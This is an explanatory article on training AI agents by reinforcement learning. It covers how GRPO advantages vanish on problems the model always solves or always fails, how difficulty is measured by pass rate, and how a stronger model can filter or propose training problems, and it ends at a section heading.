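# Using a stronger model to keep reinforcement learning problems hard for AI agents

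## How agents are trained by reinforcement, and why problems stop teaching

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make what it did in its better attempts more likely. Developers use this method to turn language models into agents, which pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools such as a command line or a web search. A model learns nothing from a problem it solves every time, and little or nothing from one it never solves, so problems that suit it at the start of training become less useful as it improves. One remedy is to have a more capable model choose the problems or write new ones.

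### The training loop

Suppose a developer wants an agent to get better at fixing bugs. A training problem might be a code repository with one failing test and an instruction to repair the fault. The model in training is the *learner*. In formulas it is called the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible next action. The *environment* is everything the learner acts on, in this case the repository and an isolated container in which code can run safely. The learner opens a file, runs the test, reads the error message, edits a line and runs the test again. One complete attempt, including all its tool calls, is a *rollout*. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a coding model from the company behind the Cursor code editor, similarly defines a rollout as a series of actions that can change the environment, with the environment's final state as the result.

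When the rollout ends, a *verifier* checks whether it succeeded. In the failing-test example, the verifier is the repository's test suite. It assigns a *reward*, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these rule-based, or verifiable, rewards from those given by reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, and by language models acting as judges. Commercial systems often combine several sources of reward. Cursor's reward for Composer 2 covers correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice, and includes a penalty for length.

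### Learning from a group of attempts

A single reward carries little information. If the learner repairs the repository once, the training algorithm cannot tell an unusually good attempt from a routine success on an easy problem. It needs a baseline, and the amount by which an attempt beats or misses the baseline is the attempt's *advantage*. An older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the learner, that predicts future reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares several attempts at the same problem with one another:

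1. The learner makes G separate attempts at one problem. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward m and divides by the group's standard deviation s, which gives the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.
4. The algorithm assigns Aᵢ to every token (word or word fragment) that the learner wrote in attempt i. It then adjusts the learner to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

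If two of eight attempts at the failing test succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The total advantage of the two successes is equal in size to that of the six failures and opposite in sign.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the formula for a success's advantage simplifies to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, here √(6/2). A rare success therefore strongly affects what the agent learns, which is useful if the success was sound and harmful if it was a fluke.

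| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none occurred |

Learning stops in the top and bottom rows. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof that, with binary rewards, only a group containing both successes and failures produces nonzero advantages. Such a group is an *informative group*. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) derives the same result for tool-using agents and calls the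 problems that produce zero advantages "zero-variance prompts". The original version of GRPO also penalises the learner for drifting too far from a reference model. That penalty still acts on a uniform group, but it carries no information about how to solve the problem.

A group of all failures is worse than a group of all successes. Eight successes usually mean the learner has mastered the problem, at least by the verifier's standard, and the loss is wasted computing. If all eight attempts fail, the learner has not yet produced anything worth reinforcing, and repeating the problem will not help until a success occurs by luck or training on other problems makes one more likely.

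Uniform groups also become more common as the learner improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of problems the learner solved on every attempt kept rising during training. Each batch therefore contained fewer problems that taught the learner anything, and the updates became noisier. To fix this, the team discarded uniform groups and kept sampling until the batch was full of informative ones. Adding this step raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points, the largest gain of the five changes they tested. The team added the changes cumulatively, so the size of the gain may partly reflect their order. The filter discards a group only after the learner has made all the attempts, which is tolerable when attempts are short, as they are in mathematics.

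Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation in step 3. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts nearly all agree, while not dividing gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers. Cursor left the division out for Composer 2. If all the attempts in a group are equally correct but differ slightly in, say, length, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns a trivial difference into a large advantage. Without the division, the two successes in the example have advantages of +0.75 and the six failures −0.25, and the advantages in a group with identical rewards are still zero.

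### What changes when the learner is an agent

A mathematics problem can be as compact as a question paired with an integer, as in DAPO's training set of about 17,000 problems. The learner writes one solution, and the reward depends on whether its answer matches the integer. By contrast, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formalises agent training as a decision process with many steps and only partial observation, and conventional preference-based fine-tuning as one with a single step and full observation. The agent with the failing test, for example, does not know which file contains the fault until it has looked.

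*Dockerless* (2026) reports that rollouts in its coding-agent training runs lasted 2,308 seconds on average, while scoring each one took between 41 and 180 seconds depending on the verifier. A group of eight rollouts therefore takes about five hours of agent time, though they can run in parallel, and if all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from them. Oversampling and discarding such groups, as DAPO does, can waste many hours of agent time.

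An agent also needs an environment to act in. For a repair problem, this includes the repository, the right versions of the software it depends on, and tests that can distinguish a real repair from a false one. The training system must start a clean copy of the environment for each rollout and reset or discard it afterwards. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead using scripted sequences of 150 actions on four kinds of infrastructure. It ranged from 23.4 to 42.5 seconds per rollout, or roughly 6,500 to 11,800 worker-hours for a million rollouts. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells such infrastructure. The overhead looks small beside the half-hour rollouts in *Dockerless*, but it excludes the work of building each environment, which a person or a model must do first.

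Finally, the reward arrives only at the end of an attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if the learner finds the right file, diagnoses the fault correctly and then makes a typing error in the fix, every token receives −0.58, including those in the correct diagnosis. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and that the final reward is a noisy guide to where an attempt went wrong.

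Total failure is also more likely on longer tasks. A learner that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with no chance to correct itself, would complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. Real agents notice and undo some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but it still falls. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that one wrong decision in a long coding task can cancel hours of correct work, and that the hardest tasks use up compute-intensive rollouts without producing any signal.

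Their solution is to save a snapshot of the environment after every turn, so that the learner can resume a failed attempt partway through. Unlike a curriculum, this leaves the problem unchanged and moves only the starting point. With the same training tasks, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on one benchmark of hard software problems from 62.7 to 74.5 percent, and training with snapshots raised it to 84.3. On a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, ordinary GRPO lowered the score from 49.4 to 39.3 percent, while the snapshot method raised it to 64.0. The resumed attempts also benefit from the verifier's error reports, so recovered signal probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

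### Curricula before language-model agents

A *curriculum* is the sequence, or changing mix, of problems that a learner trains on. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) formalised the idea for machine learning, drawing on animal training and on Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments with small networks learning a simple grammar. In one test, a network had to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of its training only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network that trained on both sets together from the start did worse, so the extra images alone could not explain the gain. In a second test, on predicting words, the benefit was statistically significant but small. Bengio and colleagues set the pace of these curricula arbitrarily, and suggested that a learner should instead concentrate on examples at the edge of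 its abilities, "neither too easy nor too hard".

Their networks received the right answer to every example, so they could learn something even from a hard one. In reinforcement learning the learner has to find a success itself, so the choice of problems can decide whether it learns at all. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* with a Minecraft maze of four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent that trained only on the full maze made no progress. An automatic teacher, a simple statistical rule with no skill at mazes, then chose among five versions of increasing difficulty. It favoured those on which the agent's score was changing fastest, including falling scores, which it treated as a sign of forgetting. With this teacher, the agent learned the maze about as well as it did with a hand-tuned curriculum.

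Other researchers had algorithms create the problems. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), generated obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training controllers to cross them, and aimed for courses that were challenging but still learnable. A generator that is rewarded whenever the learner fails tends to build mazes with no route to the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), solved this by adding a second agent and rewarding the generator for *regret*, the second agent's reward minus the learner's. The generator then gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail, and is rewarded only when the second agent does better than the learner.

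*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) returned to game levels the learner had already played, favoring those with the most estimated learning potential, instead of creating new ones. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches, with a "generator" that makes levels and a "curator" that selects among them. They found that careful selection from random levels could be enough to produce a strong curriculum, and that the regret-driven generator on its own often produced simple racing tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

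*Curator* can also mean any model or procedure that selects or writes the problems the learner trains on. A curator that writes new problems is a *proposer*. A language model stronger than the learner can fill either role. As a selector, it can attempt existing problems to help separate the hard ones from the broken ones. As a proposer, it can plant new bugs in working repositories once the old ones have become routine, as they did for Composer 2.5 when it began to solve most of its training problems. Both roles share a difficulty with the two-agent mazes, where the generator gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve, whether the maze is impossible or just too hard for them. If a stronger model replaces the second agent, its limits may determine which problems the learner sees, and perhaps how much the learner can improve.

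## Difficulty as the learner's own success rate

In reinforcement learning, a curator needs to measure how hard a problem is for the learner being trained. A problem's *pass rate*, p, is the share of the learner's attempts that succeed, and its difficulty is 1 − p. If the learner repairs a bug in six attempts out of eight, the estimated pass rate is 0.75 and the estimated difficulty is 0.25. Difficulty depends on the learner's stage of training as well as the problem, and on conditions such as the learner's tools and step limit. Even with those conditions fixed, the same bug can have a difficulty of 0.9 early in a run and 0.2 later.

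### Other measures of difficulty

Developers can often get difficulty labels without having the learner attempt the problems. People grade competition problems, a puzzle generator records how many cells of a Sudoku it left blank, and a language model can rate problems. These labels agree only loosely with what a given model can do. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, had a model with 7 billion parameters attempt mathematics problems 128 times each, and compared its pass rates with the five difficulty levels that human graders use. The model solved 86.0 percent of problems at level 1 and 52.7 percent at level 5. Across individual problems, however, the correlation between level and pass rate was only −0.34, so the human level accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in pass rates. Ratings by GPT-4o had a similar correlation,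 −0.32. Both correlations are too weak for choosing individual problems, although Shi and colleagues consider them good agreement.

Solution length is another rough guide to difficulty. Shi and colleagues give solution lengths of about 200 tokens for a grade-school problem and about 2,000 for a hard competition problem. But some long solutions are easy, such as a routine calculation or an agent's task made up of hundreds of simple steps. The difficulty can also lie in one step, such as an idea in a short proof that the learner never comes up with, or a single diagnosis in an agent's task.

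Curricula built on such labels have a mixed record. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) measures difficulty by the number of blank cells for Sudoku, the number of reasoning steps for synthetic arithmetic and the pass rate of a GPT model for programming. Ordering the problems from easy to hard beat random order on Sudoku (0.205 against 0.164), made almost no difference on arithmetic and did worse on programming (0.580 against 0.607). *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports no consistent gain over uniform sampling on deductive reasoning, whatever the model or training method. Neither result proves that the labels were at fault, but a schedule sorted by a property of the problem can easily give a learner problems it has already mastered.

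### How much signal each pass rate gives

If attempts succeed independently with probability p, a reward of 1 or 0 has variance p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. The chance of an informative group follows from the same assumption. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

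1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance of an informative group, G = 8 | Same, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 8% | 15% |

The curve is nearly flat in the middle, so a curator gains little by aiming for a pass rate of exactly 0.5. It drops steeply at the ends. As the learner improves from 0.9 to 0.99 on a problem, the chance of an informative group of eight falls from 57 to 8 percent. The curve is also symmetrical, so problems with pass rates of 0.02 and 0.98 yield informative groups equally often, although the learner has far more to learn from the first.

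Several other measures of signal also peak at a pass rate of 50 percent. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which addresses software engineering as well as mathematics, shows this for the expected number of success–failure pairs in a group, G(G − 1)p(1 − p). With eight attempts, that is 14 pairs at p = 0.5 and about one at p = 0.02. In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate the average absolute GRPO advantage as 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.6 at p = 0.9 and 0.28 at p = 0.02. Without division by the standard deviation, the average becomes 2p(1 − p), which falls proportionally faster as p approaches 0 or 1.

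Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) give a more theoretical reason to prefer medium difficulty in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They consider the best policy that training could reach under a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. They derive a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between that policy and the starting model. The bound is p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the learner's success rate, and it is highest at p = 0.5. Shi and colleagues rely on the same bound.

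However, the bound is a good approximation only when β is large. Bae and colleagues also give the exact distance, log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, this is 0.120, slightly below the bound's supposed minimum of 0.125. As β shrinks, the distance peaks at harder problems, near p = 0.1 when β = 0.1. Some systems, including DAPO, have no KL penalty. The case for medium difficulty therefore rests on how much signal each attempt yields. The amount the learner could gain by mastering a problem is a different quantity, which is largest for problems it rarely solves.

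### Why pass rates are hard to know

A few attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate p. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 produces between three and five successes in eight attempts only 71 percent of the time. Eight straight failures can come from problems of very different difficulty. They occur 85 percent of the time at p = 0.02, 43 percent at p = 0.1 and 6 percent at p = 0.3.

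Shi and colleagues tested how many attempts are needed for a stable estimate of the pass rate. Estimates from 64 attempts fell within 0.05 of the full 128-attempt figure more than 90 percent of the time, and estimates from 40 attempts did so about 80 percent of the time. These results overstate the precision of the smaller samples, because those samples were drawn from the same 128 attempts and because the average includes problems with pass rates near 0 or 1, which are easy to estimate. For a problem with a pass rate near 0.5, it takes about 270 attempts to get within 0.05 of the true rate 90 percent of the time. At the rollout times in *Dockerless*, measuring one problem that precisely would take about 170 hours of agent time.

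A problem's success rate also changes as the model trains. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) calls this "Difficulty Shift" and re-ranks only the next batch of problems at each stage, which takes less computation than re-measuring the whole collection. Li, Chen and Lu (2026) provide the most detailed measurements in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and followed 1,495 of the problems through 14 checkpoints, with 32 attempts per problem at each checkpoint. The mean pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Of the 270 problems that began in a medium band, from 0.375 to 0.625, only 56 (20.74 percent) were in it at the end. By then the band held 160 problems, 104 of which had started outside it.

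Part of this movement is sampling noise. Over 14 checkpoints with 32 attempts each, a problem whose true pass rate stayed at 0.5 would show a gap of about 0.3 between its highest and lowest estimates. Li and colleagues' finding that 55 percent of problems had a gap of at least 0.25 is therefore weak evidence of drift. Noise is probably also a large part of why 41 percent of the medium problems had already left the band by step 100 of 7,473. The later departures are harder to explain by noise.

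The ranking of the problems by difficulty changed much less than the set of problems in the band. The rank correlation between initial and final pass rates was 0.81, so problems that started out harder than others mostly stayed harder. A schedule fixed in advance can therefore keep problems in roughly the right order but be wrong about how hard they will be when the learner reaches them. When Li and colleagues trained in a fixed order from easy to hard, the 500 problems due next at step 5,500 had an average initial pass rate of 40 percent, but by then the learner's pass rate on them had risen to 56 percent.

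### Rules that attempt first and discard afterwards

A developer can deal with drift by measuring difficulty during training from the learner's own results. *MaPP* (2026) divides the rules for doing this into those that run the attempts and then filter the problems, and those that predict a problem's difficulty before the learner attempts it.

*DAPO* filters problems after the learner has attempted them, discarding groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and sampling more problems to replace them. In its main experiment, the learner was Qwen2.5-32B, and each batch held 512 problems with 16 attempts at each. *DAPO* reports that this resampling raised the score by eight points without noticeably lengthening training, because a few very long solutions already determined how long each step took and the learner needed fewer steps. This argument is weaker for agents, because each extra rollout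 also occupies an environment. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, adds attempts to each group in stages instead of fixing the number at the start.

A fixed group size also biases the selection. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that hard problems nearly always produce uniform groups, so DAPO's filter removes them and training concentrates on a narrow middle band. With 16 attempts and a pass rate of 0.02, the filter discards 72 percent of the groups. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of attempts so that hard problems get more chances at a success.

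*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) did not reproduce DAPO's gain. It reports that, with groups of eight responses, dynamic sampling used more compute and did not improve accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. DAPO's rule keeps or drops whole groups, so the experiment may have tested a different filter.

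Bae and colleagues tightened the rule. Their filter keeps a problem only if its measured pass rate falls between two thresholds, and replaces rejected problems until the batch is full. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics, with 16 problems per batch and 16 attempts at each, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks:

| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
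| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

With Qwen2.5-7B the gain was smaller, from 39.6 without a filter to 41.8 with the 0.3 to 0.7 band. Measuring pass rates during training also helped. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the filter that did this scored 29.8, while filtering once before training scored 26.3 using the learner's initial pass rates and 28.4 using a larger model's.

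With a fixed band of pass rates, the selected problems get harder as training proceeds, without anyone scheduling the increase. Bae and colleagues tested the model from before training and the finished model on the selected batches, and the later batches were harder for both.

Two features of the experiment call for caution. Training with filters that cut off only one end of the range produced scores between 23.8 and 25.9, worse than training with no filter. One of these filters removed only groups that had failed completely, and another removed only groups that had succeeded completely. Such groups carry almost no signal, so removing them should do little harm. The most likely explanation is that scores vary by a point or two from run to run, which would account for the differences between neighbouring rows of the table, though probably not the whole rise from 26.3 to 30.1. The narrowest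 band also required extra rollouts. With 16 attempts, a problem whose true pass rate is exactly 0.5 lands between 0.4 and 0.6 only 55 percent of the time, so the filter rejects nearly half of even the ideal problems. Bae and colleagues found that this setting needed the fewest updates to overtake unfiltered training, but that the extra rollouts could make the whole run longer.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports smaller effects from a comparison of fixed subsets of mathematics problems on three models. Training on medium problems alone beat training on all the problems by 0.45, 0.96 and 0.48 points. Training on hard problems alone lowered scores by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. Choosing problems that were far too hard therefore hurt much more than choosing medium ones helped. *DARE* (2026) samples most often around a difficulty of 0.5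 rather than applying a threshold, and it keeps some easy and hard problems, partly so that the learner does not forget easy skills.

### Rules that predict before attempting

The simplest predictor of whether a problem will give a training signal is the learner's recent record on it. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, a problem that gave no signal on one pass through the data usually gave none on the next. For most of training, the probability of this was above 0.8 for single-turn tool use and above 0.9 for multi-turn. The training system can therefore skip such problems before running any rollouts on them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes a similar method for mathematics, called GRESO, which uses the consistency of a problem's earlier rewards to predict when all the rollouts in a group will get the same reward.

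**A moving target.** Shi and colleagues' method, AdaRFT, separates the order of the problems from the level at which the learner is working. Each problem has a fixed difficulty score d from 0 to 100, and the system maintains a target difficulty T, which starts at 0. At each step it does the following:

1. It selects the 1,024 problems whose scores lie closest to T.
2. The learner attempts them, and the system computes the average reward R.
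3. The system moves the target to T + 50·tanh(2(R − 0.5)), within the limits of 0 and 100.

Tanh is nearly linear near zero and levels off further out, which prevents very large jumps in the target. If the learner solves 70 percent of a batch, the target rises by about 19 points; if it solves 40 percent, the target falls by about 10. The stable ranking that Li and colleagues measured helps explain why fixed scores can work here, since only the target has to adjust to the learner.

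Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B for about 100 steps on three sets of 10,000 problems: mostly hard, mostly easy and evenly mixed. Across six mathematics benchmarks, AdaRFT beat PPO in all six combinations of model and data, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. On the even mix, the smaller model scored 41.11 with AdaRFT and 37.20 with PPO, and the larger one scored 46.92 and 44.70. Filtering the problems once, to remove those with pass rates of at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent, gave 37.87 for the smaller model and 44.57 for the larger. Raising difficulty at a constant rate gave 37.27 and 44.32. Changing AdaRFT's target success rate from 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.8 lowered accuracy. When GPT-4o's difficulty ratings replaced the measured scores, AdaRFT still beat PPO, but by less.

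The difficulty scores came from a separate model that attempted each problem 128 times, or 1.28 million attempts for 10,000 problems. The published time savings exclude these attempts because they cover only the training steps. Shi and colleagues argue that many developers run such attempts anyway when they prepare their data. They chose a scoring model of middling ability, reasoning that a very strong one would solve most problems on the first try, so its results would not distinguish easy problems from moderately hard ones.

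**A bandit over categories.** Chen and colleagues' Self-Evolving Curriculum needs problems sorted into categories, such as difficulty levels, but doesn't need a score for each problem. It treats the choice of category as a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best. It measures each category by r, the average absolute advantage of the attempts at its problems, which is highest when the learner succeeds about half the time. After each step, the system updates a running average Q for each category it sampled, using Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q, where α is the weight given to the latest r. It then samples categories with high averages more often, while still trying the others. Because r is computed from attempts the learner already makes, the method requires no additional rollouts.

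In three puzzle domains, Chen and colleagues trained on the three easiest levels and tested on a harder one. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on the harder level was higher under their curriculum than under random selection, rising from 0.479 to 0.542 on Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), from 0.285 to 0.345 on zebra puzzles (a type of logic puzzle), and from 0.313 to 0.381 on ARC-1D (inferring rules from examples). The same model improved from 0.075 to 0.100 on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, or less than one more problem on average. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell slightly on Countdown and ARC-1D and rose on the zebra puzzles. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model could already handle many of the harder problems and so needed a curriculum less.

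*ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) replaces the categories with a trained selector, a small language model that reads the problems. The selector started from Qwen3-0.6B and was smaller than the learner, Qwen2.5-3B. In each round, the selector scores a random set of candidate problems, and the system samples a training batch from them that favours high scores. After the learner's update, the system divides each attempt's probability under the updated learner by its probability before the update. It multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage and averages the results over the attempts at each problem. This average estimates how much the update improved the learner on that problem, and the selector trains to favour problems with high estimates.

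Gu and colleagues compared this method with uniform sampling, with Self-Evolving Curriculum and with PCL, which trains a network to predict pass rates and prefers problems near 50 percent. The scores are the best that each method reached in its first 100 steps:

| Benchmark | Uniform | Self-Evolving Curriculum | PCL | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.74 | 58.87 | 57.24 | 62.12 |
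| Zebra puzzles | 35.12 | 36.00 | 34.12 | 37.62 |
| ARC-1D | 26.74 | 27.87 | 26.37 | 36.37 |
| MATH500 | 83.00 | 81.00 | 79.79 | 81.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.33 | 20.00 | 23.33 | 30.00 |

On all five benchmarks, rewarding the selector for estimated improvement worked better than aiming for a 50 percent pass rate. This suggests that medium difficulty is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for what helps the learner most. However, the gain on AIME is two problems out of 30, and taking the best of several measurements favours methods with erratic scores. The selector added about 9 percent to training time, and selectors of different sizes led to similar results in the long run.

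### Testing whether medium difficulty is best

Li and colleagues tested this directly on GSM8K. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The learner attempted each problem eight times, and only problems in the active difficulty band contributed to the update. The five overlapping bands, from easiest to hardest, were five to seven successes, four to six, three to five, two to four, and one to three.

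One set of runs stayed in the medium band of three to five successes throughout, re-measuring the problems as the learner changed. Another passed through the bands in order. To decide when to move on, Li and colleagues set aside 128 problems for each band and tested the learner on the current band's set every 50 updates. If the score had not improved by more than 0.0107, their estimate of measurement noise, within 100 updates, the run went back to its best checkpoint and continued from there in the next band. They repeated each kind of training with three random seeds and measured accuracy on the GSM8K test set:

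| Training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, standard GRPO | 0.6459 | 0.6414 | 0.6459 | 0.6444 |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 0.6535 | 0.6497 | 0.6535 | 0.6522 |
| Medium band throughout | 0.6459 | 0.6422 | 0.6467 | 0.6449 |
| Staged, best checkpoint in the band of 2–4 successes | 0.6558 | 0.6535 | 0.6679 | 0.6591 |
| Staged, after 100 further updates in the band of 1–3 | 0.6353 | 0.6404 | 0.6458 | 0.6405 |

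Staying at medium difficulty was no better than using every problem, even though medium problems yield the most informative groups. Moving on to moderately harder problems raised accuracy over the medium runs with every seed, by 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points. If anything, the comparison favors the other methods, because Li and colleagues report those methods' highest test scores from any point in the run but chose the staged checkpoint without looking at the test set. These results count against the claim that a curator should hold the learner at a pass rate of 50 percent.

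These results do not establish that two to four successes in eight attempts is the best band. No run trained in that band from the start, so the benefit may come from the progression through easier bands. Training in a fixed order from easy to hard, without re-measuring difficulty, came within 0.7 points of the staged curriculum on average, and with the first seed the gap was three of the 1,319 test problems. The staged runs also drew on a smaller pool of problems because some had been set aside.

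Li and colleagues attribute the drop of 1.3 to 2.2 points in the hardest band to excessive difficulty, but some of it may come from training past a peak. In two of the three seeds, the score on the set-aside problems also fell by nine to twelve points when training continued in the previous band, and the medium runs sometimes lost more than two points of test accuracy within 50 updates. A run that continued in the band of two to four successes for the same number of updates would have helped to separate the two explanations.

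GSM8K also differs greatly from agent tasks. Each attempt was a single written answer of at most 1,024 tokens, which a program could check against a known number, and the learner already solved 61 percent of the test problems before training. An agent facing long tasks may fail every attempt at much of its training set, so few problems would fall in a band of two to four successes, and finding them could take hours of rollouts per problem. A long rollout also contains many more decisions, which makes it harder to tell which ones led to the final reward and could make rare successes less reliable for training. The best band for agents could be easier or harder than the one in this study.

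### What the learner's results cannot provide

All five main selection rules were tested on mathematics or short puzzles, where each attempt takes little compute. Measuring difficulty takes far more compute when the learner is an agent. Even the rules that predict difficulty need an earlier attempt at the problem, a difficulty score from another source, or results on similar problems.

Failures are also ambiguous. If the learner fails a repair task eight times, the task may be just beyond its reach, or it may be impossible because the environment lacks a dependency or the tests reject every correct fix. Ruling out a pass rate of 0.02 with 95 percent confidence takes about 150 consecutive failures, or roughly 95 hours of agent time at the speeds in *Dockerless*, and even that would not show that the problem has no solution. Such failures leave nothing to reinforce, so *When Every Rollout Fails*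 (2026) describes exploration as the central problem on hard agent tasks. It lists outside guidance as one remedy, since guidance can propose actions the learner rarely tries.

Selection can only choose among the problems a developer already has. In Li and colleagues' sample, the number of medium problems fell from 270 to 160 in a single pass through the training data. Once a learner has mastered most of a collection, better selection cannot replace the problems it no longer learns from.

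## A stronger model as a filter on existing problems

When a learner always fails a problem, a stronger model can often solve it once and so show that it is solvable. Developers can use a stronger model to filter an existing pool of problems in three ways. It can attempt each problem, which shows whether it can find a solution. It can rate a problem's difficulty just by reading it. Or it can predict whether training on the problem will help later, for example by making other problems learnable. Attempts take the most compute and give the strongest evidence.

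### The two-model rule

The basic selection rule keeps a problem if the learner's pass rate, p, is low and the stronger model's pass rate, q, is above zero. The condition on p removes problems the learner has mastered, and the condition on q, called a *solvability filter*, removes problems that no available model has solved.

Take an invented pool of 1,000 repair tasks:

| Learner | Stronger model | Tasks | Rule |
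|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always solves | No attempt needed | 400 | Discard |
| Sometimes solves | No attempt needed | 300 | Can keep |
| Never solves | Sometimes solves | 120 | Can keep |
| Never solves | Never solves | 180 | Discard |

The rule can keep 420 tasks, or fewer if the developer sets a strict threshold for "often fails". The stronger model has to attempt only 300 of the 1,000 tasks, because the learner's successes show that the other 700 have solutions. At 16 attempts per task, the stronger model runs 4,800 rollouts instead of 16,000.

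Before filtering, 30 percent of the tasks were likely to produce an informative group. After filtering, 300 of the remaining 420 are, or 71 percent. The other 120 teach the learner little or nothing at first, but they become useful if training on the 300 raises the learner's success on them above zero. A filter based only on the learner's results could not separate these 120 from the 180 that neither model solves.

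Some of the 180 tasks are broken. Others are sound but too hard for the stronger model, and these are the ones that could help the learner surpass it. Both kinds appear in the data as repeated failures, so the rule discards both.

The number of tasks in this group depends partly on how many attempts the stronger model gets. If it would solve a task 5 percent of the time, it has a 19 percent chance of at least one success in four attempts and a 56 percent chance in 16. The choice of model also matters. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 engineering tasks written by experts, with five runs per task. The task scores of the top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six. Noise in the scores probably lowers the correlation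 somewhat, but such large gaps in both directions suggest that two equally strong models would discard different tasks if used as filters. A developer who can afford it could let several strong models try each problem and keep those that at least one model solves.

### What happens when developers filter by trial attempts

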